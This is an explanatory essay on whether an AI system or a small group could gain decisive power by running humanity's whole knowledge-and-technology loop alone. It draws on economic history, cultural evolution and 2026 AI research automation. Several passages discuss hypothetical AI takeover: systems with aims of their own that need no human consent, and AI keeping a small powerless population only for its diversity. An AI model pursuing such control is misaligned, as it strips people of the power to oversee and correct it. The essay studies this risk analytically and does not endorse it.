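# Decisive Power from Control of Humanity's Knowledge-and-Technology Loop

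## What is the knowledge-and-technology loop, and what would it mean to control it?

The knowledge-and-technology loop is the cycle in which knowledge improves technology and better technology helps people gain more knowledge. For instance, seventeenth-century experiments on air pressure led engineers to the steam engine, and puzzles about the steam engine later led physicists to thermodynamics. A slower form of the cycle is far older than science. People have always handed down tools and skills and improved them along the way, and this cumulative culture is a leading explanation of how humans came to dominate other species.

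Millions of people sustain the knowledge-and-technology loop, and none of them controls it. Progress in AI has raised the possibility that one AI system, one person with artificially enhanced abilities, or a small group with AI could come to run the whole loop alone, and that the rest of humanity might then be unable to resist. Whether this is plausible depends first on what the loop consists of and what it means to control it.

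### Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge

The best-known account of the loop comes from Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on it. *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System* (Mokyr, 2002) divides useful knowledge into two sets. Propositional knowledge describes how the natural world works. It includes all of science and simpler facts, such as the direction of the trade winds or the effect of oil on a sticking hinge. Prescriptive knowledge is instructions for doing things, like recipes. People discover propositional knowledge, such as the structure of DNA, which existed before anyone found it, but they invent prescriptive knowledge, such as how to build a diesel engine.

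Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. If people know only that the technique works, they can improve it only by luck or trial and error, and progress soon stops. Mokyr (2003), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, describes the world before 1750 as one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". A wider base helps inventors see which details to adjust and which projects are hopeless, such as the alchemy that occupied Isaac Newton.

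Technology in turn helps produce new knowledge. When a technique works and no one knows why, scientists have a puzzle to solve. Instruments let them see and measure what they otherwise could not. Mokyr's Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), gives the example of X-ray crystallography, which led to more than 20 Nobel prizes. Rosalind Franklin used it in the research that revealed the structure of DNA.

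The cycle is not guaranteed to keep going. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, takes a condition for positive feedback from Mokyr's book *The Gifts of Athena*: "growth in one increases the marginal product of the other". This means that each advance in science increases what a little more work on technology yields, and each advance in technology does the same for science. Without this feedback, a burst of invention dies away, as happened after the mechanical clock and the casting of iron.

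Mokyr also asks how far invention responds to what a society wants. He imagines a number that is 0 when inventions appear at random, like mutations, and 1 when research delivers whatever people need. No real society has been at either extreme. He puts the number close to 0 in most fields before 1750 and higher after 1800, though luck still played a large part. A party that controlled the loop when the number was near 0 would still get its inventions mostly by chance.

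### Water wheels, books and patents

The water wheel, a major source of power in the eighteenth century, provides an example of the loop. Koschnick, drawing on the historian Terry Reynolds, describes how theorists such as Parent, Bernoulli and Euler tried to work out how a water wheel should behave. They had no full theory of moving water, and their first predictions were usually wrong, but their unsettled debates gave engineers specific questions to start from. Until then, builders had asked little more than whether a particular design would work. John Smeaton and others now experimented systematically with working models and measured the quantities that mattered. Traditional wheels were roughly 30–40% efficient, and the improved designs reached 60–80%. Theorists then used the engineers' results to correct hydrodynamics, the science of moving fluids.

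There are similar stories about pottery and dyeing, but nobody knows how typical such stories are. Koschnick, an economist at the University of Southern Denmark, therefore tested Mokyr's claim on a whole country's printed output, using about 300,000 English book titles and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. The titles are useful because English publishers of the time filled the front page with a summary of the book, about 55 words long on average.

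Few books of the period cite one another in a countable form, so Koschnick measured influence from the wording of their titles. A language model turned each title into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for titles with similar meanings. The model was trained mostly on early texts so that it would represent "fire engine" as a steam engine. The innovation score compares a title with the 20 most similar titles that appeared in its field over the next 20 years, and with the 20 most similar earlier ones. A title scores above 1 if it is closer to the later titles than to the earlier ones.

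The spillover score measures borrowing from the other kind of knowledge. A navigation manual, say, scores above 1 if it is closer to recent work in astronomy, physics and the like than earlier navigation manuals of its sort had been. With Ω for propositional and λ for prescriptive knowledge, Mokyr's condition then becomes a pair of elasticities, which state how much innovation changes, in percentage terms, when spillovers change:

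β(Ω→λ) = ∂ ln Innovation(λ) / ∂ ln Spillover(Ω→λ)

β(λ→Ω) = ∂ ln Innovation(Ω) / ∂ ln Spillover(λ→Ω)

The feedback is positive when both are above zero. Koschnick estimated them for successive twenty-year periods, comparing titles within the same field and year.

Before 1720, technical works that borrowed more from theory were less innovative, so the elasticity from science to technology was negative. One reason is that early theory was often wrong. The doctrine that nature abhors a vacuum, for example, led people to expect that a suction pump could raise water to any height, when the limit is about 10 metres. Other borrowings were sound but useless in practice, such as a burning glass for melting metal. The relationship began to change in the 1720s and 1730s and was positive from about 1740. From technology to science, the relationship was neutral until 1740 and then positive. In 1760–1779,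 a doubling of spillovers from science to technology was associated with 10.6% more innovation, and a doubling in the other direction with 8.3% more.

Koschnick ran placebo tests to check whether all English prose was simply converging on one style. These tests repeat the calculation with fields that ought not to matter. Borrowing from poetry, drama, prophecies or travel writing showed no such rise after 1740, nor did borrowing from learned but impractical subjects such as rhetoric. No other subject class in the catalogue had a stronger relationship in 1760–1779 than the science–technology pair, which gives a p-value of 0.022, the lowest possible with that many placebos. In 1740–1759 only medicine had a stronger one, and Mokyr would count medicine as propositional knowledge anyway. Koschnick also had a language model rewrite the titles in a plain style, which changed more than half the words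 but left the main results the same.

This is good evidence that something changed around 1740 in the direction Mokyr said, but weaker evidence about how much the change mattered. Each of the two main estimates uses only about 3,000 of the 300,000 titles, since most books were about neither science nor technology. The innovation score is noisy, with a raw correlation with patent citations of only 0.02 between 1720 and 1799. Koschnick found no significant effect in textiles, the industry people associate most with the Industrial Revolution, and stresses that the results are associations. Because the elasticities are not growth rates, both can be positive while the loop produces only modest growth.

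Between 1740 and 1779, technical works by fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific society, drew on science 8.7% more than other technical works did. Works by members of the Society of Arts, founded to promote useful knowledge, drew on it 13.3% more. This bears directly on control because the loop seems to have depended on places where scholars and craftsmen could meet.

### The steps of a modern loop

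Two kinds of knowledge are enough for an economic historian, but to see who could run the loop today, we need to divide it more finely. The order below is simplified, since real projects skip steps and return to earlier ones.

| Step | The work | Who mostly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Choosing a problem worth solving | Scientists, funding agencies, companies |
| Theory | Explaining and predicting | University and company researchers |
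| Experiment | Testing ideas against nature | Laboratory scientists, technicians, volunteers in medical trials |
| Instrument | Building the tools of observation | Specialist makers of microscopes, lasers, sensors and computers |
| Design | Turning a result into a product or process | Engineers |
| Manufacture | Making it in quantity | Factories, and the mines, power stations and shippers that supply them |
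| Use | Operating it and finding its faults | Companies, public services, households |
| Income | Paying for the next round | Customers, taxpayers, savers, investors |

The later steps are easy to underrate. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of the research behind that year's economics prize, gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, which stayed on paper because nobody had the practical, technical and commercial knowledge to build it. Mokyr argues that sustained growth began in Britain because it had many artisans and engineers who could turn a drawing into something people would buy. As for income, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the prize, built a model in which companies pay for research because a better product brings them a temporary monopoly. The money they invest comes ultimately from household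 savings, and in that sense households that save are part of the loop.

No single party can do all eight, partly because nobody knows enough. Mokyr defines a society's knowledge as the union of what its individual members know. An engineer can use the results of quantum mechanics without understanding it, as long as someone else does and the engineer can reach that person or their books without too much effort or expense. This division of knowledge makes a large loop so productive, but it also means that anyone who wanted to run the loop alone would first have to gather what millions of specialists know.

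Much of that is not in any document. Even a cooking recipe assumes that the reader can tell when water is boiling, and Mokyr argues that no set of instructions can ever be complete. The reader needs a codebook to interpret the instructions, that codebook requires another, and the chain eventually ends in tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how people gain through practice. A party that stole every blueprint in the world would still lack this knowledge, which young scientists pick up by imitation in the laboratory.

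No country has ever had the loop to itself. In Mokyr's account of steam power, Evangelista Torricelli in Italy showed that air has pressure. Denis Papin, a student of the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, built a model engine, and Thomas Newcomen put a working one into service in England in 1712. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits an engine's efficiency, James Joule in England measured how work converts to heat, and Rudolf Clausius in Germany reconciled their findings. Britain, the most advanced country of the age, led the Industrial Revolution but relied on foreign inventions such as chlorine bleaching, the Jacquard loom and the Leblanc process for making soda. Mokyr thinks the Industrial Revolution would have happened without Britain, a few decades later, which would mean Britain could not have stopped the loop by dropping out.

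Mokyr goes further and treats this dispersal as a condition of progress. In his Nobel lecture, he lists the things innovation needs, including a free market for ideas in which no single entity has too much "market power". If he is right, a loop controlled by one party might work badly. How far this applies to AI depends on why dispersal helped. It may have helped because human authorities punish people who contradict them, and because inventors need rewards and somewhere to flee to. An AI system might have neither problem. Or it may have helped because nobody can tell in advance which ideas are right, so many independent attempts work better than one plan. That would also apply to AI, though a single owner could presumably set many copies to work on rival ideas. The historical record cannot settle this, because every researcher in it was human.

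### Contributing, owning and controlling

People speak loosely of "controlling" technology when they mean quite different things.

Contributing to the loop means doing some of its work, and even a very large contribution is not control. Around 1830, Joseph Jackson Lister, an amateur optician, reduced the image distortion of microscopes from 19 to 3 percent. Instruments of this kind later enabled Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch to establish the germ theory of disease. Few people have contributed more, but Lister directed none of what followed. AI systems already contribute in this sense; in December 2025 Mokyr called AI "a fabulous RA" (research assistant). If AI systems did nine tenths of the work and people remained necessary for the last tenth, people could still stop the loop by refusing to do their part.

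Owning part of the loop, such as a patent, a factory or a secret, means having the right or the practical ability to exclude others from it. Owners can charge for access or deny it, and the owner of something that everybody needs and nobody can replace has real power. But owners tend to lose this exclusivity. Pierre Louis Guinand, a Swiss glassmaker, discovered in 1798 how to make far better optical glass by stirring it while molten, and kept the method secret. In 1827 his son sold it to a French manufacturer, who sold it on to a firm in Birmingham. Patents have a different weakness. In Aghion and Howitt's model, as the Nobel Prize account explains, a patent protects a company from imitation but not from a rival with something better. Owners also depend on others, however strong their position. A company with the world's best chip factory still needs electricity, chemicals, spare parts, staff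 and customers.

A party fully controls the loop if it can run every step, including physical production, without anyone else's help or consent. One test is whether it could still run experiments, build new instruments and machines, and keep the power on if everyone outside it stopped cooperating tomorrow, ending all deliveries, repairs, sales and loans. Such a party would need energy, materials and the means to process them, but it would no longer need income, since money is a way of getting other people to help.

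No company comes close to passing this test. A large country comes closer, and the United States or China could probably keep some version of the loop going in isolation. But a country is not a single party in the relevant sense, because its government depends on millions of scientists, engineers and workers who can strike, emigrate or quietly do less than their best. Force only partly solves this problem, because a ruler cannot easily check whether a frightened expert has shared all of his tacit knowledge. AI is different in principle because software and robots might do the work of all these people, and whoever controlled the machines would then not need anyone else's cooperation.

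### From control to decisive power

A group can control its own knowledge-and-technology loop without having power over others. A self-sufficient colony on a remote island, for example, would completely control its small, slow loop and threaten no one. Such independence becomes dangerous when the group also gets far ahead of others in knowledge and technology.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard terms for this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. The advantage is a capability, while a singleton is a state of affairs, so a party could have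 the advantage and decline to create a singleton. A singleton could also come about without conquest, since Bostrom's definition covers a world democracy or a set of global norms with effective enforcement, as well as a tyranny or a dominant AI.

Grace also cautions that the group that builds a powerful AI system may not be the group that decides what it does. For example, a government might take over a company's project. Grace adds that AI systems could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without any of them having a decisive advantage, because different people might own different copies and use them for different ends. Grace describes this as the usual outcome for new technology. In the same piece, the researcher Paul Christiano argues that because technologies normally spread, anyone who expects AI to give one small group a decisive advantage has to explain why AI is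 unusual.

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, offered a possible explanation based on an idea narrower than "artificial general intelligence". He called it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA would be an AI system, or a collection of systems, able to do all the human work that speeds up science and technology. He argued that computers already help with innovation but cannot do every part of it, so its pace depends on the number of human minds, which grows slowly. PASTA systems could be copied. If they were also as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, research would increase the number of minds doing research, and science could advance explosively.

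The idea linked automated research to humanity's fate in two ways. Explosive scientific progress might quickly produce technologies that change what kind of civilisation exists. And because developers train such systems by trial and error, without understanding much of how they work inside, the systems might end up with aims of their own. Karnofsky thought PASTA would more likely than not be developed this century.

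PASTA overlaps with control of the loop but differs from it, because Karnofsky's definition covers research and leaves open who commands it. If a thousand competing companies each ran such systems, nobody would control the loop. A single company could have the only such system and still depend on outsiders for chips, power and raw materials until its machines could supply those too. And if the systems did have aims of their own, the AI, rather than the company that built it, might end up needing nobody's consent.

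## Did humans come to dominate other species through individual minds or through the loop?

The most familiar argument that AI could dominate humanity is about individual minds. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes humans' dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. His later book of the same title compares humans with gorillas. The Oxford Martin School's web page announcing the book, *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the comparison in its usual form: the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and humanity's fate would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence.

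Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), prefers chimpanzees. François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, had complained that people who expect an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that this was a "good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". The argument has three steps:

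1. Humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are smarter.
2. AI systems will become smarter than humans, by a similar margin or a larger one.
3. So AI systems will dominate humans.

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that Step 1 generalises from a single pair of species. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, yet they do not dominate leopards, which sometimes kill them. The timing also fits Step 1 poorly, because most of the growth in human power came very late, in people whose brains were presumably much like those of their ancestors. A comment under the post dates *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago, farming to about 12,000 and modern-style writing to perhaps 5,000.

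### What isolated people can invent

Researchers who study cumulative culture have a different explanation. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they argue that this advantage is not nearly enough, because nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

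Their main example is the Arctic. The Central Inuit of northern Canada stitched their clothes with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They lit and heated their snow houses with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. They had no good wood for bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn and antler, curved them backwards to store more energy, and lashed a web of sinew to the back to keep them from snapping.

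In 1846 the ice trapped Sir John Franklin's British expedition at King William Island. The expedition had a large library and had set out with three years' food. The island is rich in animals, and the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Franklin's men had about two years to learn how to feed themselves, but they all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–1904. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

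Franklin's expedition is a poorly controlled experiment, because lead from tinned food may have weakened his men, and there were 129 of them in a country where the Inuit lived in small groups. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case, since they were living in their own territory. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears, and custom required the survivors to bury these things with their owners. For about 40 years the Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams. They remembered that the tools had existed but could not work out how to make them. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

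Henrich had earlier modeled such losses in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In the model, a group's size and how well its members are connected partly determine how fast its technology improves, or whether it decays. He applied the model to Tasmania, where the tool kit became simpler after the island lost contact with mainland Australia.

Culture can also preserve useful practices that a clever individual would abandon. Bitter manioc contains cyanide, which people remove by long leaching and toasting. Amounts too small to taste still do serious harm over the years, so a cook who relied on her own judgement would see no reason to complete the process. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* takes this example from Henrich and concludes that people sometimes have to maintain a useful practice against their own reasoning.

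In the laboratory, Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple learning programs design virtual tools. Individual reasoning mattered a good deal for innovation, but groups made more complex tools than any isolated person could in the same time. Large groups with only partial contact between their members did best.

Henrich concludes from evidence of this kind that intelligence alone "isn't the whole story, or the most important part of the story", as he told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The claim that it isn't the whole story is well supported. It is harder to establish that it isn't the most important part, because the ability to learn from others is itself a feature of individual brains. A chimpanzee could not have learned from the Netsilik as Amundsen did. Bostrom's essay credits brains with "the accumulation of technical,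 economic, and scientific advances", so he and Henrich could agree that brains made cumulative culture possible and that cumulative culture then made humans powerful. They would still differ about what to expect from a new kind of mind that was much smarter but had no culture behind it.

### Can the step happen twice?

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) argues that AI could not be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. He finds two differences of kind between the species. Humans have a symbolic language in which they can represent and develop complex ideas, and they improve on their ancestors' tools. Both were steps from zero to one. People can still improve their predictions of planetary motion, but nobody can again go from having no physics to having some. He adds that both steps happened mostly between early and modern humans, as knowledge and technology improved each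 other. This is Mokyr's feedback loop on a longer timescale, and Vinding calls it a story of recursive self-improvement.

Other species' capacity for cumulative culture may not be quite zero. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a 2025 review, describes bighorn sheep that people had moved to new ranges. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations they began to, and they became better at reaching the high pastures in time for fresh grass. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) challenges the idea that only humans can learn from others what they could never have discovered alone. Still, neither sheep nor bees have anything like human technology, so Vinding could restate his claim as one about a very large difference of degree.

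A more serious problem is that a gap can be decisive even when both sides have taken the step. Yudkowsky imagines showing an air conditioner design to someone in 1517. That person had language, books and a long technological tradition, but could not have recognised the design as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. Vinding anticipates such arguments by quoting the writer Ramez Naam, who says that physics, economics and game theory already allow us to describe even a computer the size of the solar system. That is a fair answer to the claim that a future intelligence would be incomprehensible, but it doesn't address the worry about power, because people can understand the general nature of an opponent and still lose.

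Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a related doubt in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. Ngo had once found it fairly convincing that AI would take off suddenly because humans had. He changed his mind after concluding that the human leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift that would not occur when people train AI. Yudkowsky replied that one threshold in human history is a reason to expect others in the history of AI, which looks simple only because it has not happened yet. Ngo answered that people would do whatever AI systems could not, which would smooth the transition. He said the change was abrupt for humans because they had no other intelligent species to learn from.

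Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) compares how much learning culture and natural selection pass on. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. In most animals, death erases nearly all of this learning, and only a slight genetic change reaches the next generation. If culture passes on even one part in 10,000, it preserves the equivalent of more than 100,000 updates per generation, compared with a single update by natural selection. Human progress accelerated when culture removed this bottleneck. Pope argues that AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training and deleting millions of small ones.

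Paul Christiano had similarly argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to accumulate culture, so that ability could appear abruptly, whereas developers select for usefulness all the time (summarised in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*). One reply to Pope, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, questions this account of evolution. It argues that many species have found ways round the genetic bottleneck, so it is surprising that none before humans had made such a large and easy gain.

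Pope argues persuasively against using the human leap as evidence that AI will make a sudden one. The argument is less reassuring about the loop, because Pope says a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems do AI research or deliberately gather new data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. In both cases, AI systems would be taking over steps of the loop.

### How far one game can carry the point

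Vinding also objects to a scale of intelligence that often accompanies the chimpanzee comparison. It puts chimpanzees at 60, the "village idiot" at 90, Einstein at 100, and future AI hundreds of points higher, so all humans are bunched together with vast space above them. He tests this picture on chess, using Elo ratings, which measure players' relative strength. A human beginner is rated about 300, an expert 2000–2199, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating of any human. Estimates put a perfect player at around 3600. About 2,600 points therefore separate a beginner from Carlsen, compared with only about 700 between Carlsen and perfect play.

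Computers also took a long time to cross the human range in chess. They could beat a novice in the 1950s, but Garry Kasparov, then the best human player, did not lose a match to one until 1997. By then computers had about a million times more processing power.

Chess is good evidence that human ability can vary widely, and Yudkowsky has since moved slightly toward this view. In the 2021 discussion he accepted that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein was somewhat wider than he used to think, because the AlphaGo programs took a couple of years to go from professional level to beating the world's best at Go. He added that AI had crossed the human range faster in Go than in chess.

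The other half of the example, the short distance from champion to perfection, is less reassuring than it looks. A rating difference D translates into an expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With D = 718, the best human would score about 1.6% against a perfect player, or roughly three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. The gap is small compared with the human range, but it decides nearly every game. The ceiling comes from the rules of chess. Once a player makes no mistakes, further thought gains nothing, and nobody knows of a similar limit close above human ability in engineering or biology. Each chess game also starts with equal pieces on both sides, whereas in the knowledge-and-technology loop, whoever wins one round has better instruments and more money for the next. We can learn very little from chess about how ability turns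 into power, and Vinding himself says that it does not give the full picture.

Yudkowsky uses a game to argue the opposite. In 1999 Kasparov played a single game against thousands of people, who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters, and he won. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine badly. But Kasparov had learned from generations of other players, and the crowd had only one game to pool its ideas. Both sides drew on chess culture, so the match compared two ways of using it.

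AlphaGo Zero is a much better example for him. It began with the rules of Go and no human games, played against itself, and after three days was far stronger than any human. It had in effect recreated and then surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. This refutes the idea that a machine always needs human culture. But the program relied on a kind of accumulation, not just isolated cleverness, because each version learned from games played by earlier versions. The rules of Go also let the computer generate perfect practice data very easily. To accumulate knowledge of biology in the same way, an AI system would have to grow cells and wait for the results.

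### Levy's castaways

Neil Levy's *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016) applies the cultural account to AI. Levy thinks people fear superintelligence because of what he calls the Martian intuition, after the film in which a stranded astronaut survives by scientific ingenuity. Real castaways do worse, as members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia did in 1861. Local Aboriginal people gave them cakes made from nardoo seeds. The men then rejected further help and prepared nardoo themselves, grinding the seeds and mixing the powder with water as they had seen others do. But they left out the roasting, so the meals were filling but depleted their vitamin B and probably hastened their deaths.

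Levy also describes an experiment in which adults used a rake, tines down, to pull in sweets. Chimpanzees turned the rake over, which worked better, but children copied the adults' inefficient method. He suggests that copying is so valuable to humans that evolution made children do it even when a little thought would serve them better. Levy concludes that an AI system with great processing power and no culture might well have less intellectual power than humanity, however intelligent it was.

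Developers have not built AI systems of that sort. They train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues including Henrich, treats the results as models of human culture. A comment under the chimpanzee post suggests that someone who magically had today's computers and code in 1950 might have got little out of them, because there was no internet to train on. So the first half of Levy's argument applies to few current systems. Modern AI resembles Amundsen more than Franklin, although Mokyr's account of tacit knowledge implies that it has been trained on descriptions of many skills it has never practised.

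Levy had partly foreseen this. He accepted that an AI system could learn human techniques from digitised books and newspapers, but thought this would give it a lasting advantage only if the world did not change. Otherwise, it would have to keep adding to the culture. This still seems right, so an AI system could have read everything and still not be running the loop.

But AI systems may be much better than people at passing knowledge on. Bostrom notes that each copy of an artificial mind can begin with everything its predecessors knew, whereas every human child starts almost from nothing. The Polar Inuit lost the skill of making kayaks because a few people died, but a company with backups of its model would not lose skills in that way. AI systems can also work in parallel and pool their results. In 2021 Ngo objected that it was hard to make a neural network do better by giving it more computing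 power while it was running, but by 2026 agents could start copies of themselves, give them separate parts of a task and combine the results.

### Could AI systems supply their own diversity?

In the second half of his paper, Levy accepts that AI systems could acquire culture and improve it faster than people do. He remains optimistic because groups reason better when their members disagree. People look for evidence in favour of their own theories and find fault with other people's. This is a weakness in a lone thinker, but in a varied community it means that someone scrutinises every theory. Like-minded groups tend to drift towards more extreme versions of their existing beliefs. AI systems would therefore benefit from human diversity and have a reason to keep people alive, in good enough conditions to keep thinking about questions that interest the AI.

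Whether this works depends on whether AI systems could disagree usefully among themselves, and recent evidence suggests that they can to some extent. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a short article in *Science*, describes earlier research, which two of the three co-authored, on the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. In their written reasoning, these models simulate several voices that question and correct one another, which the researchers call a "society of thought". When the researchers deliberately strengthened this conversation, they found that it helped cause the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, but the habit grew when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

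A debate inside one model is probably a poor substitute for independence, since all the voices share the same training and may share its blind spots. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that current models produce a single conversation, without the specialisation and structured disagreement of an effective organisation. But an owner with enough computers could train many different models and keep them partly separate so that they did not all settle on the same ideas. Derex and Boyd's result about partial contact suggests this would help.

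Evidence from Go gives Levy's argument some support. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo appeared. Some of the players' new moves differed both from earlier human play and from AlphaGo's, so people can still contribute variety after a machine has overtaken them. However, AlphaGo Zero reached its strength without any such contribution. Levy's argument holds only if human variety is worth more to an AI system than the resources people use, and Go provides no evidence that it is.

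Even if Levy is right, his argument offers people little protection. An AI system could get its diversity from a small, well-treated population with no political power. He also says that human thinking will be worth more to AI systems if people do not fall too far behind, so AI systems would have less reason to keep people as the gap widened. Levy leaves the question open, acknowledging that AI systems might simulate diversity or simply outpace human culture.

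Evans and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion through a different argument. They argue that every earlier intelligence explosion was social, from larger primate groups to language and then to writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding the economy those accounts helped to run. They see language models as the next stage, "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". They therefore call the idea of a single mind that improves itself and leaves everyone behind "almost certainly wrong", and expect a mixed society of people and AI agents whose institutions check one another.

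The history may well be right, but it does not rule out concentrated power. A million agents can argue among themselves and still belong to one company or serve one goal. Yudkowsky argues against Chollet that the number of agents matters little if, from the outside, they behave like a single agency pursuing a goal. Armies and firms have always combined many minds under one command. People may build the institutions that Evans and colleagues want, but the social nature of intelligence does not guarantee that they will.

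The first step of the chimpanzee argument should therefore be that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans have a loop that chimpanzees lack. Individual brains mattered chiefly because they made that loop possible. An AI system could be smarter than any person and still be unable to dominate people because it depended on them for experiments, machines and electricity. A system that took over the whole loop would have the source of human power, and it could copy its knowledge instead of teaching it to each new generation. But people would start from a better position than chimpanzees did, because they already run the loop and own the laboratories, factories and power stations that an AI system would need.

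## How much of the loop can AI systems run without people?

In late 2026, AI systems can do much of the loop's thinking alone but very little of its physical work. They have proved famous mathematical conjectures and write most of the code at the companies that build them, but none could repair the power stations that supply their electricity.

### Mathematics and other theory

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Physicists had used the theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, for half a century without anyone showing that its equations define a consistent theory. The proof settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which has carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000. The other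 half, the "mass gap", requires a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) reported that this half was still open in late November.

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859 while studying the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

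which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. Apart from the negative even numbers, he suggested, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are scattered.

The Yang–Mills proof is written in a formal language, and a checking program has confirmed that each line follows from the axioms and the lines before it. Readers therefore don't have to trust the AI system or follow its reasoning. When answers can be generated and checked this cheaply, it makes sense to run a system that nearly always fails. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives an example from cryptography. Half a dozen mathematicians might come up with one promising new way to factorise large numbers each year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand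 candidate algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

The Yang–Mills proof still required human judgment. A checking program can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement matches what physicists mean when they say the theory exists. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that the earlier human work it builds on had not received proper credit. The proof does depend on that work, but this gives people no control over what AI systems do next, because mathematicians cannot withdraw a published theorem.

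Outside mathematics, theory needs a continuing supply of facts. Protein structure is the best-known example. Generous and colleagues calculate that at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would not have predicted structures as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined experimentally over about fifty years. In a field without such an archive, someone has to collect the data before an AI system can do the theory.

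### AI research and what the figures count

AI research comes closest to a complete loop inside a computer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Almost all of this is software work, and a better AI system produced in one round can start on the next as soon as it is ready.

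The most widely quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts approved code regardless of who had the idea for it, so an engineer may have described a change in detail and reviewed it afterwards. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

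Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, tried to work out what eight times the code means for research. A common formula in economics shows the kind of reasoning involved. Suppose research output R depends on code C and on everything else that researchers do, E:

R = C^a × E^(1−a)

Here a is the importance of code, between 0 and 1. If C rises eightfold and E stays the same, R rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 2 if a is one third and about 2.8 if a is one half. In every model Kwa (2026) tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. But this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling. The assumption seems likely to overstate the gain, because people use code for less important things when it is easier to produce. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27% of the work employees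 did with Claude was on tasks nobody would otherwise have done.

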